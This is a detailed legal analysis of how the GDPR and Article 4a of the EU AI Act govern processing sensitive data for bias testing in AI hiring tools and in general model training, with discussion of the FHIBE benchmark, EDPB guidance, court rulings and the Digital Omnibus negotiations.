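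Sony designed the consent form for its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to comply with the GDPR. Median pay for the people photographed was 12 times the applicable minimum wage, and they can withdraw at any time and keep the money. When someone withdraws, Sony issues a new version of the dataset without that person's images and instructs everyone who downloaded the old one to delete it (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Participants also agreed that withdrawal would not affect publications or technology that others had already derived from their data. For publications, this matches the general rule that withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a model still contained someone's personal data, however, such a clause would not remove that person's rights under the GDPR.

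The benchmark revealed differences that a less detailed collection would miss. Across eight tasks, such as detecting faces and estimating poses, models more often performed best for people aged 18 to 29, with lighter skin or Asian ancestry, and worst for people over 50, with darker skin or African ancestry. The pattern varied between models. Face-verification models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and Xiang and colleagues traced the gap to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hairstyles without collecting more women's faces.

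Paying participants also introduced distortions. Sony excluded 5,855 of the 28,703 images it collected, about one in five, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not have been the person shown. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay, and higher rates for groups that were hard to recruit, tempted some people to submit other people's photographs. The images removed in this fraud check more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so removing them changed the benchmark's composition. In many tasks, models also did better on FHIBE than on images scraped from the web, probably because participants stood close to the camera and in the middle of the picture.

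FHIBE cannot replace the hiring firm's own test because it measures how well a model handles photographs, while the firm needs to know whom its tool selects from its own applicants. Its terms of use also forbid using it to evaluate certain high-risk applications at work. Residents of California could not take part, nor could residents of Illinois, Texas and Washington, which have specific statutes on biometric data. Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting the images and a further $450,000 on checks, legal services and the data platform, not counting the time of the 25 staff involved. That is roughly $380 for each person in the benchmark, which has about as many people as the firm has applicants.

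## Article 4a of the AI Act: permission to use sensitive data against bias

Since 27 July 2026, the Amsterdam office has had an alternative to asking applicants for consent. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act lets organisations process special-category data to find and correct bias in AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and meets six further conditions. The firm may therefore use data on the ethnicity of applicants who never returned a consent form, but the article does not require applicants to disclose it.

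The firm's role determines what it may do. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. If the firm bought its scoring tool from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. If the firm built the tool itself, it is both.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

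The AI Act of 2024 had a narrower exception in Article 10(5). It covered only providers of high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use (such as hiring or credit scoring) or by their role as a safety part of certain products. Van Bekkum mentions a Dutch dating app that fell outside the exception. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the app's developer could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk, so Article 10(5) would not have let the developer collect users' ethnicity for that purpose.

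Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) deleted it six days earlier, so nobody could ever rely on it.

The European Commission first proposed the replacement in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in November 2025. The proposal opened the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. It also lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else.

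The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the lower standard. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted on 20 January, recommended strict necessity for every organisation that uses the exception. A February draft recital in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) restored strict necessity, but the operative text took longer to change. According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Council and the Parliament both returned to strict necessity for providers of high-risk systems but kept "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) dates their provisional agreement to 7 May. The final text requires strict necessity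 from everyone.

| Text | Providers of high-risk systems | Other providers, and all deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(5), 2024 | Strictly necessary | No permission |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Necessary | Necessary and proportionate |
| Council and Parliament positions, March 2026 | Strictly necessary | Necessary and proportionate, for serious kinds of bias |
| Article 4a, in force since July 2026 | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary, for serious kinds of bias |

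### When the permission applies

The AI Act's application clause does not mention Article 4a by name, but it makes the first two chapters, which include the article, apply from 2 February 2025. Article 4a did not exist until 27 July 2026, so that is the earliest date on which anyone could have relied on it. Recital 9 is less precise, because it ties the start of the permission to the Act's entry into application, which could mean the general application date of 2 August 2026. Both dates have passed, so the difference matters only to an organisation that processed data in the six days between them.

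The duties for high-risk systems apply later, from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that Annex III includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so the 2027 date applies to hiring tools.

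The permission in paragraph 1 of Article 4a starts before the duty it refers to, which is the duty to check for bias in Article 10(2), points (f) and (g). Recital 9 explains that the early start lets providers prepare for the duty. Some vendors may never have the duty, because a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

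### Strict necessity and the six conditions

Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" through the case law of the Court of Justice. A measure is necessary if no less intrusive measure would also achieve the aim. To be strictly necessary, it must also have a well-defined aim and be closely fitted to it. The Court applied this standard in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), when it struck down an EU directive on keeping telecommunications data because its rules did not limit the intrusion precisely enough.

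"Checking for bias" is too vague an aim, so the hiring firm has to name the groups it will compare, the measure it will use and the smallest gap it needs to detect. These determine how many people's data it needs. Van Bekkum suggests using a sample if it would serve as well as the full dataset, and the firm can calculate how large the sample must be with a statistical technique called power analysis. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent, it needs about 390 people from each group, so it could draw 780 of its 2,000 applicants at random. To detect a gap of five percentage points, it would need about 1,565 from each group. That is more than it has, which would justify using all 2,000. A firm that has not decided which gap matters cannot show that using either 780 or 2,000 people's data is strictly necessary.

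The six conditions, lettered (a) to (f), are cumulative, so one failure makes the processing unlawful.

**Other data is not enough (a).** The firm must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. The evidence for this is a written account of what it tried and why that fell short. If the tool scores invented CVs differently when only the name changes, the firm has found a bias without using anyone's ethnicity and may not need real ethnicity data at that stage. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode are another option. Van Bekkum thinks they would probably have been unrepresentative in the student-grant example, because they describe everyone in an area, not just the students who receive grants. Applicants for one employer's jobs are just as unlikely to resemble their neighbours. Synthetic data may still require the exception,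 since a developer needs a sample of real data to make a realistic imitation.

**Limits on re-use, and current security (b).** The firm needs technical barriers to re-use as well as a policy against it. It could show that its database blocks anyone from exporting the labels or linking them to the recruiters' system, and that another department keeps the key to the codes. Because the article requires "state-of-the-art" protection, the firm's obligations may grow as better methods become practical, so it should date its security review and repeat it. He and colleagues ran encrypted fairness calculations on a working recruitment platform, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the firm's statistician needs to see individual labels.

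**Controlled access (c).** Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality may use the data, and the firm must document their access. The firm would need a list of names, signed confidentiality agreements and a log of every time someone opened the file. If a recruiter who handles live applications appears in that log, the firm will struggle to show that it prevented misuse.

Under condition (d), no other party may receive or access the data. The firm could prove compliance with a map of everywhere the labels go, including backups and remote technical support, and with the reports it sends out, which should contain only totals.

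**Deletion (e).** The firm must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It should set the retention period before it collects any data and keep proof of deletion. It is harder to tell when the bias has been corrected. If the firm retrains the tool, it needs the labels again to check whether the ratio has risen from 0.80, so the bias should count as corrected only after that test. If the first test finds no bias, only the retention period applies.

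**Written reasons (f).** The firm's GDPR record of processing must explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the aim. The sample-size calculation and the account of the failed alternatives would provide that explanation, but a phrase such as "for fairness purposes" would not.

The GDPR's ordinary principles, including accuracy, also apply. Ethnicity is hard to record accurately because it does not rest on a single criterion, as the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finance* (2017). Van Bekkum considers both self-description and fixed categories compatible with human rights, and knows of no established best practice. Estimates from surnames are less accurate for individuals, so the firm could justify them as strictly necessary only if asking applicants had produced too few answers or a badly skewed set.

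### Why the firm still needs a basis in Article 6

The GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, in Article 9(2)(g), requires a specific law. Article 4a supplies one, which Dutch law does not do for employers. Recital 9 classifies bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest and treats Article 4a's limits and safeguards as the way to comply with Article 9(2)(g).

If the firm breaks one of the six conditions, it loses its exception and also breaches Article 9 of the GDPR. The EDPB and EDPS stressed that data protection authorities are the main supervisors of this processing. In Amsterdam, the authority is the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which can impose the GDPR's higher fines.

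A firm that relies on Article 4a still needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, because the six conditions apply "in addition to the provisions" of that regulation, although Recital 9 also calls Article 4a a "legal basis", which could suggest otherwise. The Commission's draft had referred only to the GDPR's "safeguards", and a company might have argued that a lawful basis is not a safeguard. The final text returned to the 2024 wording, which fits the Court's ruling in C-667/21 that using sensitive data requires both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

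Van Bekkum regarded legal obligation, in Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, as the most plausible basis, because the AI Act requires providers to examine their datasets for bias. The postponement weakens that argument for now, since a duty that starts in December 2027 can hardly make processing necessary in 2026. A vendor that tests its hiring tool early would therefore do better to rely on legitimate interests. So would a vendor whose older tool never comes under the duty, and so would the hiring firm, as a deployer.

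The choice of legal basis affects the test results, because applicants cannot object to processing based on a legal obligation. Article 4a lets the firm include people who did not reply to a request for consent, but while the firm relies on legitimate interests, it may still lose those who object. Relying on consent would lose more people, because the test would leave out everyone who ignored the request.

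### Deployers and systems that are not high-risk

Paragraph 2 extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of any other AI system or model. It covers the hiring firm that bought its tool and would also cover the dating app.

These organisations must meet all the conditions in paragraph 1, and the bias they look for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The paragraph specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. For example, if a vendor retrains a hiring tool on the careers of people hired with its help, the new data will leave out the applicants it wrongly rejected.

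Recital 9 gives tools that score applications for public permits or licences as one example of systems outside the high-risk category. Ethnic bias in hiring clearly meets the test, because EU law prohibits it. But a shop checking whether its music recommendations suit Catholics and Protestants equally well would have trouble identifying a likely harm.

Paragraph 2 expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. The EDPB and EDPS had found the Commission's draft unclear on this point and asked legislators to state whether they meant to extend the duty to everyone. The legislators chose not to extend it. The hiring firm therefore does not breach Article 4a if it buys a tool and never tests it by ethnicity, but it remains liable under equality law if the tool discriminates.

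The permission also depends on the use of AI. The Act's definition of an AI system depends largely on whether the software infers how to produce its outputs, and the legislators intended to exclude simple programs. If the firm's recruiters chose candidates by hand, or added up points in a spreadsheet, the firm could not use Article 4a to test their choices for ethnic bias, although the recruiters might discriminate more than the tool does. For the same reason, it is doubtful that the firm could record the ethnicity of earlier applicants to compare the tool with the recruiters it replaced. The firm would have to argue that the comparison is strictly necessary to detect bias in the tool itself.

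### Can the provider of a high-risk system monitor it?

Paragraph 1 permits processing "in accordance with" points (f) and (g) of Article 10(2), which concern the datasets that developers use to train, validate and test a system. Van Bekkum read the same reference in Article 10(5) strictly. On that reading, a provider may use sensitive data to look for bias in its datasets, but not to look for bias that arises from the model or from a customer's use of the system, or to monitor the system after release. He and colleagues also concluded that the exception stopped at development, which is why they built their monitoring system on consent.

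The strict reading causes difficulty even before release, because the vendor's most useful test is to run the tool on a set of applications and compare selection rates, which examines the tool's results as well as the data. This test should still qualify, since paragraph 1 refers to bias detection "in relation to high-risk AI systems", and bias in a training set often shows up only in the system's results on a testing set.

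Monitoring after release is harder to fit within Article 4a. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use, so it would be odd if a dating app's provider could use ethnicity data for monitoring but a hiring tool's provider could not. Article 10(2)(f) also mentions outputs that influence future inputs, which happens mainly in systems already in use. But Article 4a(2), which doesn't mention datasets, names every kind of provider and deployer except providers of high-risk systems. Recital 9 keeps the old limits, and van Bekkum believed legislators deliberately left out monitoring to prevent providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life. Because exceptions to Article 9 of the GDPR should be read narrowly, a vendor that collects labels purely for monitoring takes a serious legal risk.

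There are two ways around the problem. First, a vendor that releases a new version needs to test it, and may collect a fresh testing set for that purpose under paragraph 1. This would not justify a nominal update every month just to keep collecting data. Second, the hiring firm can do the monitoring as a deployer under paragraph 2 and send the vendor the totals, which identify nobody if the groups are large enough. Article 72 already allows for monitoring data from deployers.

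Pooling totals also helps when each employer has few applicants. Suppose that 50 employers use the tool, that each has 40 applicants from group B, and that the tool selects 40 per cent of them. One employer's selection rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, but the pooled rate for all 2,000 applicants has a margin of about 2. An employer with 40 such applicants could hardly claim that its own test was strictly necessary, since the sample would be too small to show whether the tool is biased. Its best argument would be that the data are necessary for the pooled result.

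A deployer cannot monitor indefinitely under Article 4a, just as it cannot under legitimate interests, because it must delete the labels after correcting the bias. Repeated tests with a stated reason, such as a new version of the tool or a change in the mix of applicants, fit Article 4a better than a permanent file of labels. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and the EDPB and the Commission have announced joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. Either document could address the vendor's position.

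### Do outside auditors and processors count as "other parties"?

Condition (d) bars the firm from letting "other parties" receive or access the data. An outside auditor who takes away a file of names and ethnicities is clearly another party. It is less clear whether the term covers a processor, such as a cloud host or a statistical consultancy that works only on the firm's instructions.

The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors and people who work under the controller's direct authority. If "other parties" in Article 4a has the same meaning, the firm may use a cloud host under a proper contract. Condition (c) supports this reading because it already provides for authorised persons with confidentiality obligations. The reading is also practical, since many companies store almost nothing on their own machines. However, legislators did not use the GDPR's defined term, and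 the words "otherwise accessed" are broad. A cautious firm would encrypt the labels and keep the key itself, so that the host cannot read them.

An auditor can also work without taking the labels. She could write the program that calculates the selection rates, and the firm's statistician could run it and give her only the totals. She would have to trust that the firm used the right file, unless she could check the number of records and the selection results against another source. Or she could work on the firm's premises under its authority and confidentiality rules, though the more she follows the firm's instructions, the less independent she is.

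Removing the names before sending the file to the auditor may not satisfy condition (d). Under C-413/23 P, coded records remain personal data for the firm even if they are not for the auditor, and condition (d) restricts what the firm does with them. A regulator might therefore judge the transfer from the firm's position, as the Court did with the duty to inform people.

Van Bekkum takes a more favourable view of third parties that already hold the data lawfully. In his analysis of the same condition in Article 10(5), he suggested that a provider might obtain data from a trusted third party or a national statistics office instead of collecting them itself, though he thought the condition ruled out whole platforms for sharing data. The condition restricts what happens to the data once the provider has them, so it does not obviously forbid the provider to receive them. But the body that passes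 them on needs its own legal grounds for doing so.

The condition causes the most trouble between the hiring firm and its vendor. The firm can measure how the tool treats its applicants, but usually only the vendor can change the model, and the vendor may not receive the firm's labelled records. Van Bekkum noted that the AI Act does not require deployers to help providers remove discriminatory effects, and Article 4a adds no such requirement. The firm can tell its vendor that the ratio is 0.80 and that the driving-licence requirement accounts for the gap, which may be enough to fix a simple tool. A vendor that needs individual records to retrain a complex tool will have to collect its own.

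### Can "correction" include training on ethnicity?

Article 4a permits correction as well as detection, and Article 10(2)(g) describes this as appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" bias. Neither article specifies whether a firm may include ethnicity in the training process, and the answer depends on how the firm uses it.

Suppose the firm built its own tool and trained it on 2,000 past applications, of which recruiters accepted 500 of 1,000 from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. It can give each application a weight that determines how strongly it influences the model:

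| | Accepted | Weight | Rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 0.90 | 500 | 1.10 |
| Group B | 400 | 1.125 | 600 | 0.917 |

With these weights, each group counts as 450 accepted and 550 rejected, so the model no longer learns that recruiters accepted A applicants more often. The model never receives ethnicity as an input, so the firm can score new applicants without knowing their group. Article 4a should cover this ordinary form of bias correction if the firm has reason to think that the old decisions were biased. If those decisions reflected a genuine job requirement, there would be no bias to correct and the weights would distort the data.

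The weights are sensitive because anyone who sees 1.125 beside an application knows that the applicant belongs to B. The firm must protect the weighted file like the original labels and delete both at the same time.

Article 4a should also cover Sharma's "adjuster" for proxy features, provided that weighting or removing a feature would not work as well with less data.

Making ethnicity an input to the finished tool would require knowing every new applicant's ethnicity and would conflict with equality law. The same is true of setting a separate cut-off for each group. Using ethnicity as an input is also hard to reconcile with deleting the data once the bias has been corrected.

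Article 4a does not cover general model training. The Commission has proposed a separate amendment to the GDPR to cover sensitive data processed in such training.

### Objections to the wider permission

The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension beyond high-risk systems in principle. They reasoned that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that undetected bias may harm more people than the processing needed to find it. But they feared abuse, and asked legislators to limit the permission to cases where the likely harm is serious enough to justify using sensitive data. They also asked for examples of such cases.

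Legislators partly met these requests by restoring strict necessity, listing the harms that count and giving permits and licences as an example. But they did not adopt the phrase "sufficiently serious", and almost any ethnic bias in a system that makes decisions about people could have "a negative impact on fundamental rights". The list of harms therefore excludes trivial uses but does little to separate moderate risks from grave ones. Most of the protection comes from strict necessity and the six conditions.

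The firm judges its own compliance, which is the weak point for people whose data it collects. It decides that synthetic data are inadequate, records the reasons in an internal file and starts processing. Article 4a does not require it to get an authority's approval or publish its reasons. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can obtain documentation that the AI Act requires companies to keep, through the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act, but somebody first has to suspect a problem. A firm that wanted a list of its applicants' religions could write a plausible justification, and an inspector might not see it for years.

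A further objection applies to disability, where a group comparison may reveal little while requiring very private data. Suppose that 60 of the firm's 2,000 applicants are disabled and 12 of those are blind. A selection rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points for the 60 and 28 points for the 12. If the tool rejects blind applicants because it cannot read the files their software produces, but treats applicants with diabetes normally, merging all disabled applicants into one group would hide the problem. The firm would learn more by asking a few blind volunteers to test the application process. Condition (a) should lead the firm to use that method, since it could detect this bias effectively without recording the other applicants' disabilities.

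## Special-category data in general model training under the GDPR

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool trains a language model to read CVs better, using 200,000 old applications and text scraped from the web, such as staff pages, professional profiles and forum posts. Some applicants mention a church choir or a year of sick leave, and some forum users write about an illness under their own names. The training data therefore contain thousands of sensitive facts about identifiable people, even though the vendor has no interest in anyone's religion or health.

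Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing special-category data whether or not the vendor wanted it, and none of the exceptions fits model training well. The vendor cannot ask millions of strangers for explicit consent, and the exception for data that people have made public themselves does not cover what others wrote about them. Courts and data protection authorities have tried to resolve the problem through interpretation, and the EU's legislators are now negotiating a new exception.

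### Data the developer wants and data it sweeps up

Some developers use sensitive data deliberately because their purpose requires it. A company that trains a medical chatbot on patients' stories needs the health information in them, and a company that labels photographs by ancestry to make face recognition equally accurate for everyone needs the ancestry data. Both need an Article 9 exception before they start, such as explicit consent, which Sony obtained for its image benchmark.

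The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping define "incidental and residual" special-category data as data that the controller does not intend to process but that gets into the dataset to some extent despite measures to prevent this. For the data to qualify, a developer must therefore have taken measures to keep it out, even if it never intended to process it. A developer that copied an entire forum for people with diabetes without filtering could hardly call the health data incidental.

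The same words can involve incidental or deliberate use of special-category data, depending on what the vendor does with them. An applicant's union membership is incidental when the model learns from "treasurer of the union branch" as it does from any other phrase. The vendor uses that membership deliberately if it searches its files for applicants who held union posts to see whether the tool scores them lower.

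Article 4a of the AI Act can cover that search but not the ordinary training. It permits only processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the developer by definition does not need the leftover data. Its conditions also do not suit ordinary training. The developer would have to delete the data once it had corrected the bias, which is difficult if the model has memorised them. It would also have to keep the data from other parties, but a customer might be able to extract them from the model with the right question.

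### When a trained model still contains personal data

The vendor's duties after training depend partly on what personal data remains in the model. The EDPB adopted its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December 2024 at the request of the Irish supervisory authority. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting the personal data of people in the training set, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to judge this case by case, as SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) reported.

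A scoring formula with one weight for each of thirty features would normally count as anonymous, but a language model that memorised the CV of a real union branch treasurer and can name her would not. To show that its model is anonymous, the vendor would need records of how it reduced the personal data in its training set and how well the model resisted attempts to extract that data. If an authority cannot confirm the claim from those records, the vendor has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

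The EDPB accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests for the training itself if it passes the three-step test, and it named building a conversational assistant and building a fraud detector as suitable purposes. Its 2026 draft adds examples from web scraping. In one, the balance would generally favour a developer that uses only text people have manifestly made public, limits memorisation, lists its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. In another, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without safeguards against misuse, could not rely on legitimate interests.

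The Opinion does not resolve the church choir problem because the EDPB left Article 9 out of its analysis, except to recall the rule on mixed datasets in C-252/21. A developer that passes the three-step test must still comply with Article 9.

Unlawful training can also affect organisations that had no part in it. If a court finds that the vendor trained its model illegally, and personal data remain in the model, authorities decide case by case whether the original breach also makes the vendor's continued use unlawful. If the hiring firm uses the model as a separate controller, it should first check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. A firm that ignored a published ruling against its vendor would have difficulty defending its own use.

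According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the earlier breach should not affect deployment if the controller can show that the model is anonymous and that deploying it therefore involves no processing of the original personal data. The firm would still need a lawful basis for processing the data of new applicants it scores. For the breach itself, authorities can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase the data. The EDPB did not rule out an order to delete the model.

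### The search-engine judgment and the Cologne ruling

The Court of Justice has already had to adapt Article 9 to a business that cannot know in advance what data it will collect. In C-136/17, *GC and Others* (24 September 2019), four people wanted Google to remove links from the search results for their names, including one that described a man as the public relations officer of the Church of Scientology. The Court held that the ban on processing special-category data applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator must therefore examine a link when the person concerned asks, but need not inspect the whole web beforehand.

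The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied this reasoning to AI training on 23 May 2025, in case 15 UKl 2/25. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an urgent injunction, which the court refused. The court accepted legitimate interests as the lawful basis because Meta needed large amounts of data that it could not reliably anonymise, used only public posts, left out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses, and let users object or make their posts private.

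The court held that users who reveal special-category data about themselves on a public account have manifestly made it public, so an exception to the Article 9 ban applies. People mentioned by other users have not done so, but the court relied on *GC and Others* to hold that the ban takes effect for them only once they ask for the information to be removed from the post or the training data.

That last step is open to serious objections. The text of Article 9 does not make the ban depend on a request. If a user posts that her colleague is off work with depression, the colleague may not know about the post, let alone the training. In C-252/21, which also concerned Meta, the Court of Justice applied the ban to mixed datasets without requiring anyone to complain first. Google indexes pages that other people publish, whereas Meta runs the platforms on which the posts appear and decided to train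 on them. A commentary in The National Law Review on the EDPB's later use of the same judgment adds that a search engine can always undo the harm by removing a link, but a developer cannot easily remove one fact from a trained model.

The Cologne court had a reason to look beyond the text. A literal reading would also have outlawed Google's search engine, and the Court of Justice avoided that result by asking what the operator could realistically do. But the Cologne judges decided in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination and without referring the question to the Court of Justice. Their ruling shows that the argument can succeed, but it does not settle the law.

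The later German proceedings added little. The Hamburg data protection commissioner had been considering urgent measures against Meta but dropped them within days of the ruling. On 12 August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an application by the Dutch foundation SOMI against the same training because it found that the matter was not urgent, so it did not have to decide whether the Cologne court was right about Article 9.

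### The EDPB's stricter version

In July 2026 the EDPB also drew on *GC and Others*, but it asks much more of developers than the Cologne court did. Its draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October, would relax the ban for scraped training data only if four conditions hold:

- The processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant ways.
- The developer processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose.
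- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and how far, the data include sensitive information, and so to prevent its collection.
- The developer does what is within its power to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

Before collecting data, the developer has to define precise collection criteria, filter out sensitive data and exclude certain kinds of website. Afterwards it must delete any sensitive data as soon as it finds them, test whether people can extract them from the model, and filter and keep monitoring the model's outputs. These duties apply even if nobody complains. If a person asks for deletion, a plausible indication that the data are sensitive is enough to support the request.

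Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* describes the result as a distinction between intentional processing, which needs an Article 9 exception, and residual processing, which is not necessarily unlawful without one. The first of the four conditions leaves considerable doubt because the EDPB does not explain which similarities to a search engine matter. A search engine directs people to a source, while a language model is trained on it and may reproduce it without attribution.

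The draft covers only data that private organisations obtain from outside sources, so it applies to the vendor's scraped web pages but not to its 200,000 old applications. The comparison with a search engine would be weak for the applications anyway, because the vendor has a known number of documents in a familiar format, with the applicants' names and addresses. It could remove the line about the choir or ask the applicant for consent, and under current law it should do one or the other before training.

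### What the Commission proposed and what the Council kept

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle the matter by amending the GDPR. The proposal is in the data part of its "Digital Omnibus", which is separate from the AI Act amendments that produced Article 4a.

A new Article 9(2)(k) would lift the ban for the development and operation of AI. A Council of the EU note describes the exception as one for controllers that do not aim to process sensitive data but end up with some. They would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

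The Commission's proposed Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the usual balancing test. It would also give people an unconditional right to object. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the article would clarify the law without transforming it, since developers already rely on legitimate interests.

In April 2026 the member states in the Council rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, although the EDPB and EDPS had been willing to accept it with safeguards. On 21 October the Council agreed a negotiating position (ST 14756/26) that restored the article as Article 88 bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany objected mainly over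 trade secrets.

According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council kept an exception to Article 9 only for sensitive data that are present in training data incidentally and as a residue. A company may not collect such data on purpose and must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, it must prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, explains the reasoning behind these limits in more detail. The exception would not cover sensitive data that people give an AI system while using it, such as an illness mentioned in a prompt. Developers would have to take precautions throughout the life of the model, for example by filtering data at the collection stage, and document their assessment. They could leave memorised data in a model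 if removing the data would mean re-engineering the model.

| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data covered | Data left over despite precautions | Incidental and residual data, but not data that users supply | Incidental and residual data |
| When the developer finds some | Remove them | Erase them | Delete them |
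| When it may keep them | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is impossible or takes manifestly disproportionate effort | Deletion is technically impossible |
| Legitimate interests for AI | New Article 88c | Confirmed in the recitals | New Article 88 bis |

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament gave the proposal jointly to its industry and civil liberties committees. They published a joint draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission, so any of these provisions may still change.

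### The argument over the change

Supporters of a written exception argue that filtering cannot remove all sensitive data. Suppose the vendor scrapes ten million web pages, and 100,000 of them reveal something sensitive about an identifiable person. A filter that catches 99 per cent of those pages misses 1,000, and one that catches 99.9 per cent still misses 100. On a literal reading of C-252/21, either remainder could bring the whole collection under the ban, so a developer gains no legal protection by improving its filter. Slaughter and May consider incidental collection practically unavoidable when developers scrape at scale. With a written exception, developers would at least know which precautions are sufficient, and authorities would know what to enforce.

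Legal certainty is also the main argument for Article 88 bis. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, says that developers often struggle to rely on legitimate interests in practice, even though authorities accept AI development as a legitimate interest. Truth on the Market recommended adopting both of the Commission's provisions. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark complained that the narrower exception and the loss of Article 88c had left little simplification for AI. The October text brought the article back, which addressed half of that complaint.

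Some critics of the present law would change Article 9 more fundamentally. The European Law Institute's *Simpler, fairer, more effective* suggests, among other proposals, restricting it to sensitive processing operations, so that its application would depend on what an organisation does with data and not only on what the data might reveal. That would help many organisations besides AI developers, but it would also make the law's application depend heavily on how organisations describe their own activities.

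The most prominent opponent is noyb, the Austrian privacy group that Max Schrems founded. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls the Council's position a "digital expropriation". The group argues that companies could train on decades-old chats and social media posts, including those of people who were never their customers, without asking anyone. It expects the benefits to go mainly to large American companies, which hold the most data. Schrems made a similar case in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

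Article 88 bis refers to legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), so, as Cornelißen points out, the balancing test would still apply. Noyb therefore overstates its case when it claims that AI processing would become lawful automatically. Its criticism of the safeguards is stronger. The Council's article refers to the existing, conditional right to object in Article 21 and the general duty in Article 24 to organise compliance, both of which would apply anyway. The unconditional right to object in the Commission's version would have added a safeguard, although ztfr.eu calls the right to object largely theoretical once a model has been trained on the data.

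The objections to the Article 9 exception are different, and in some ways stronger. The National Law Review commentary argues that output filters do not reduce the intrusion on people's rights, because the data stay in the model's weights and the filter only hides them. A supporter could reply that a fact nobody can retrieve does little harm, but this holds only while the filter works. If anyone can download the weights, users can run the model without the developer's filter. A developer that published such a model knowing that it contained memorised health data would arguably be passing those data to third parties, which the Council's text forbids.

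Latvia objected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. For example, an archive that copies web pages for historians also collects sensitive facts by accident, but the exception would not cover it. Supporters can answer that AI poses a special problem because removing an item from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. But this answer also exposes a weakness in the exception, since developers of larger and more expensive models can more easily argue that removal is infeasible.

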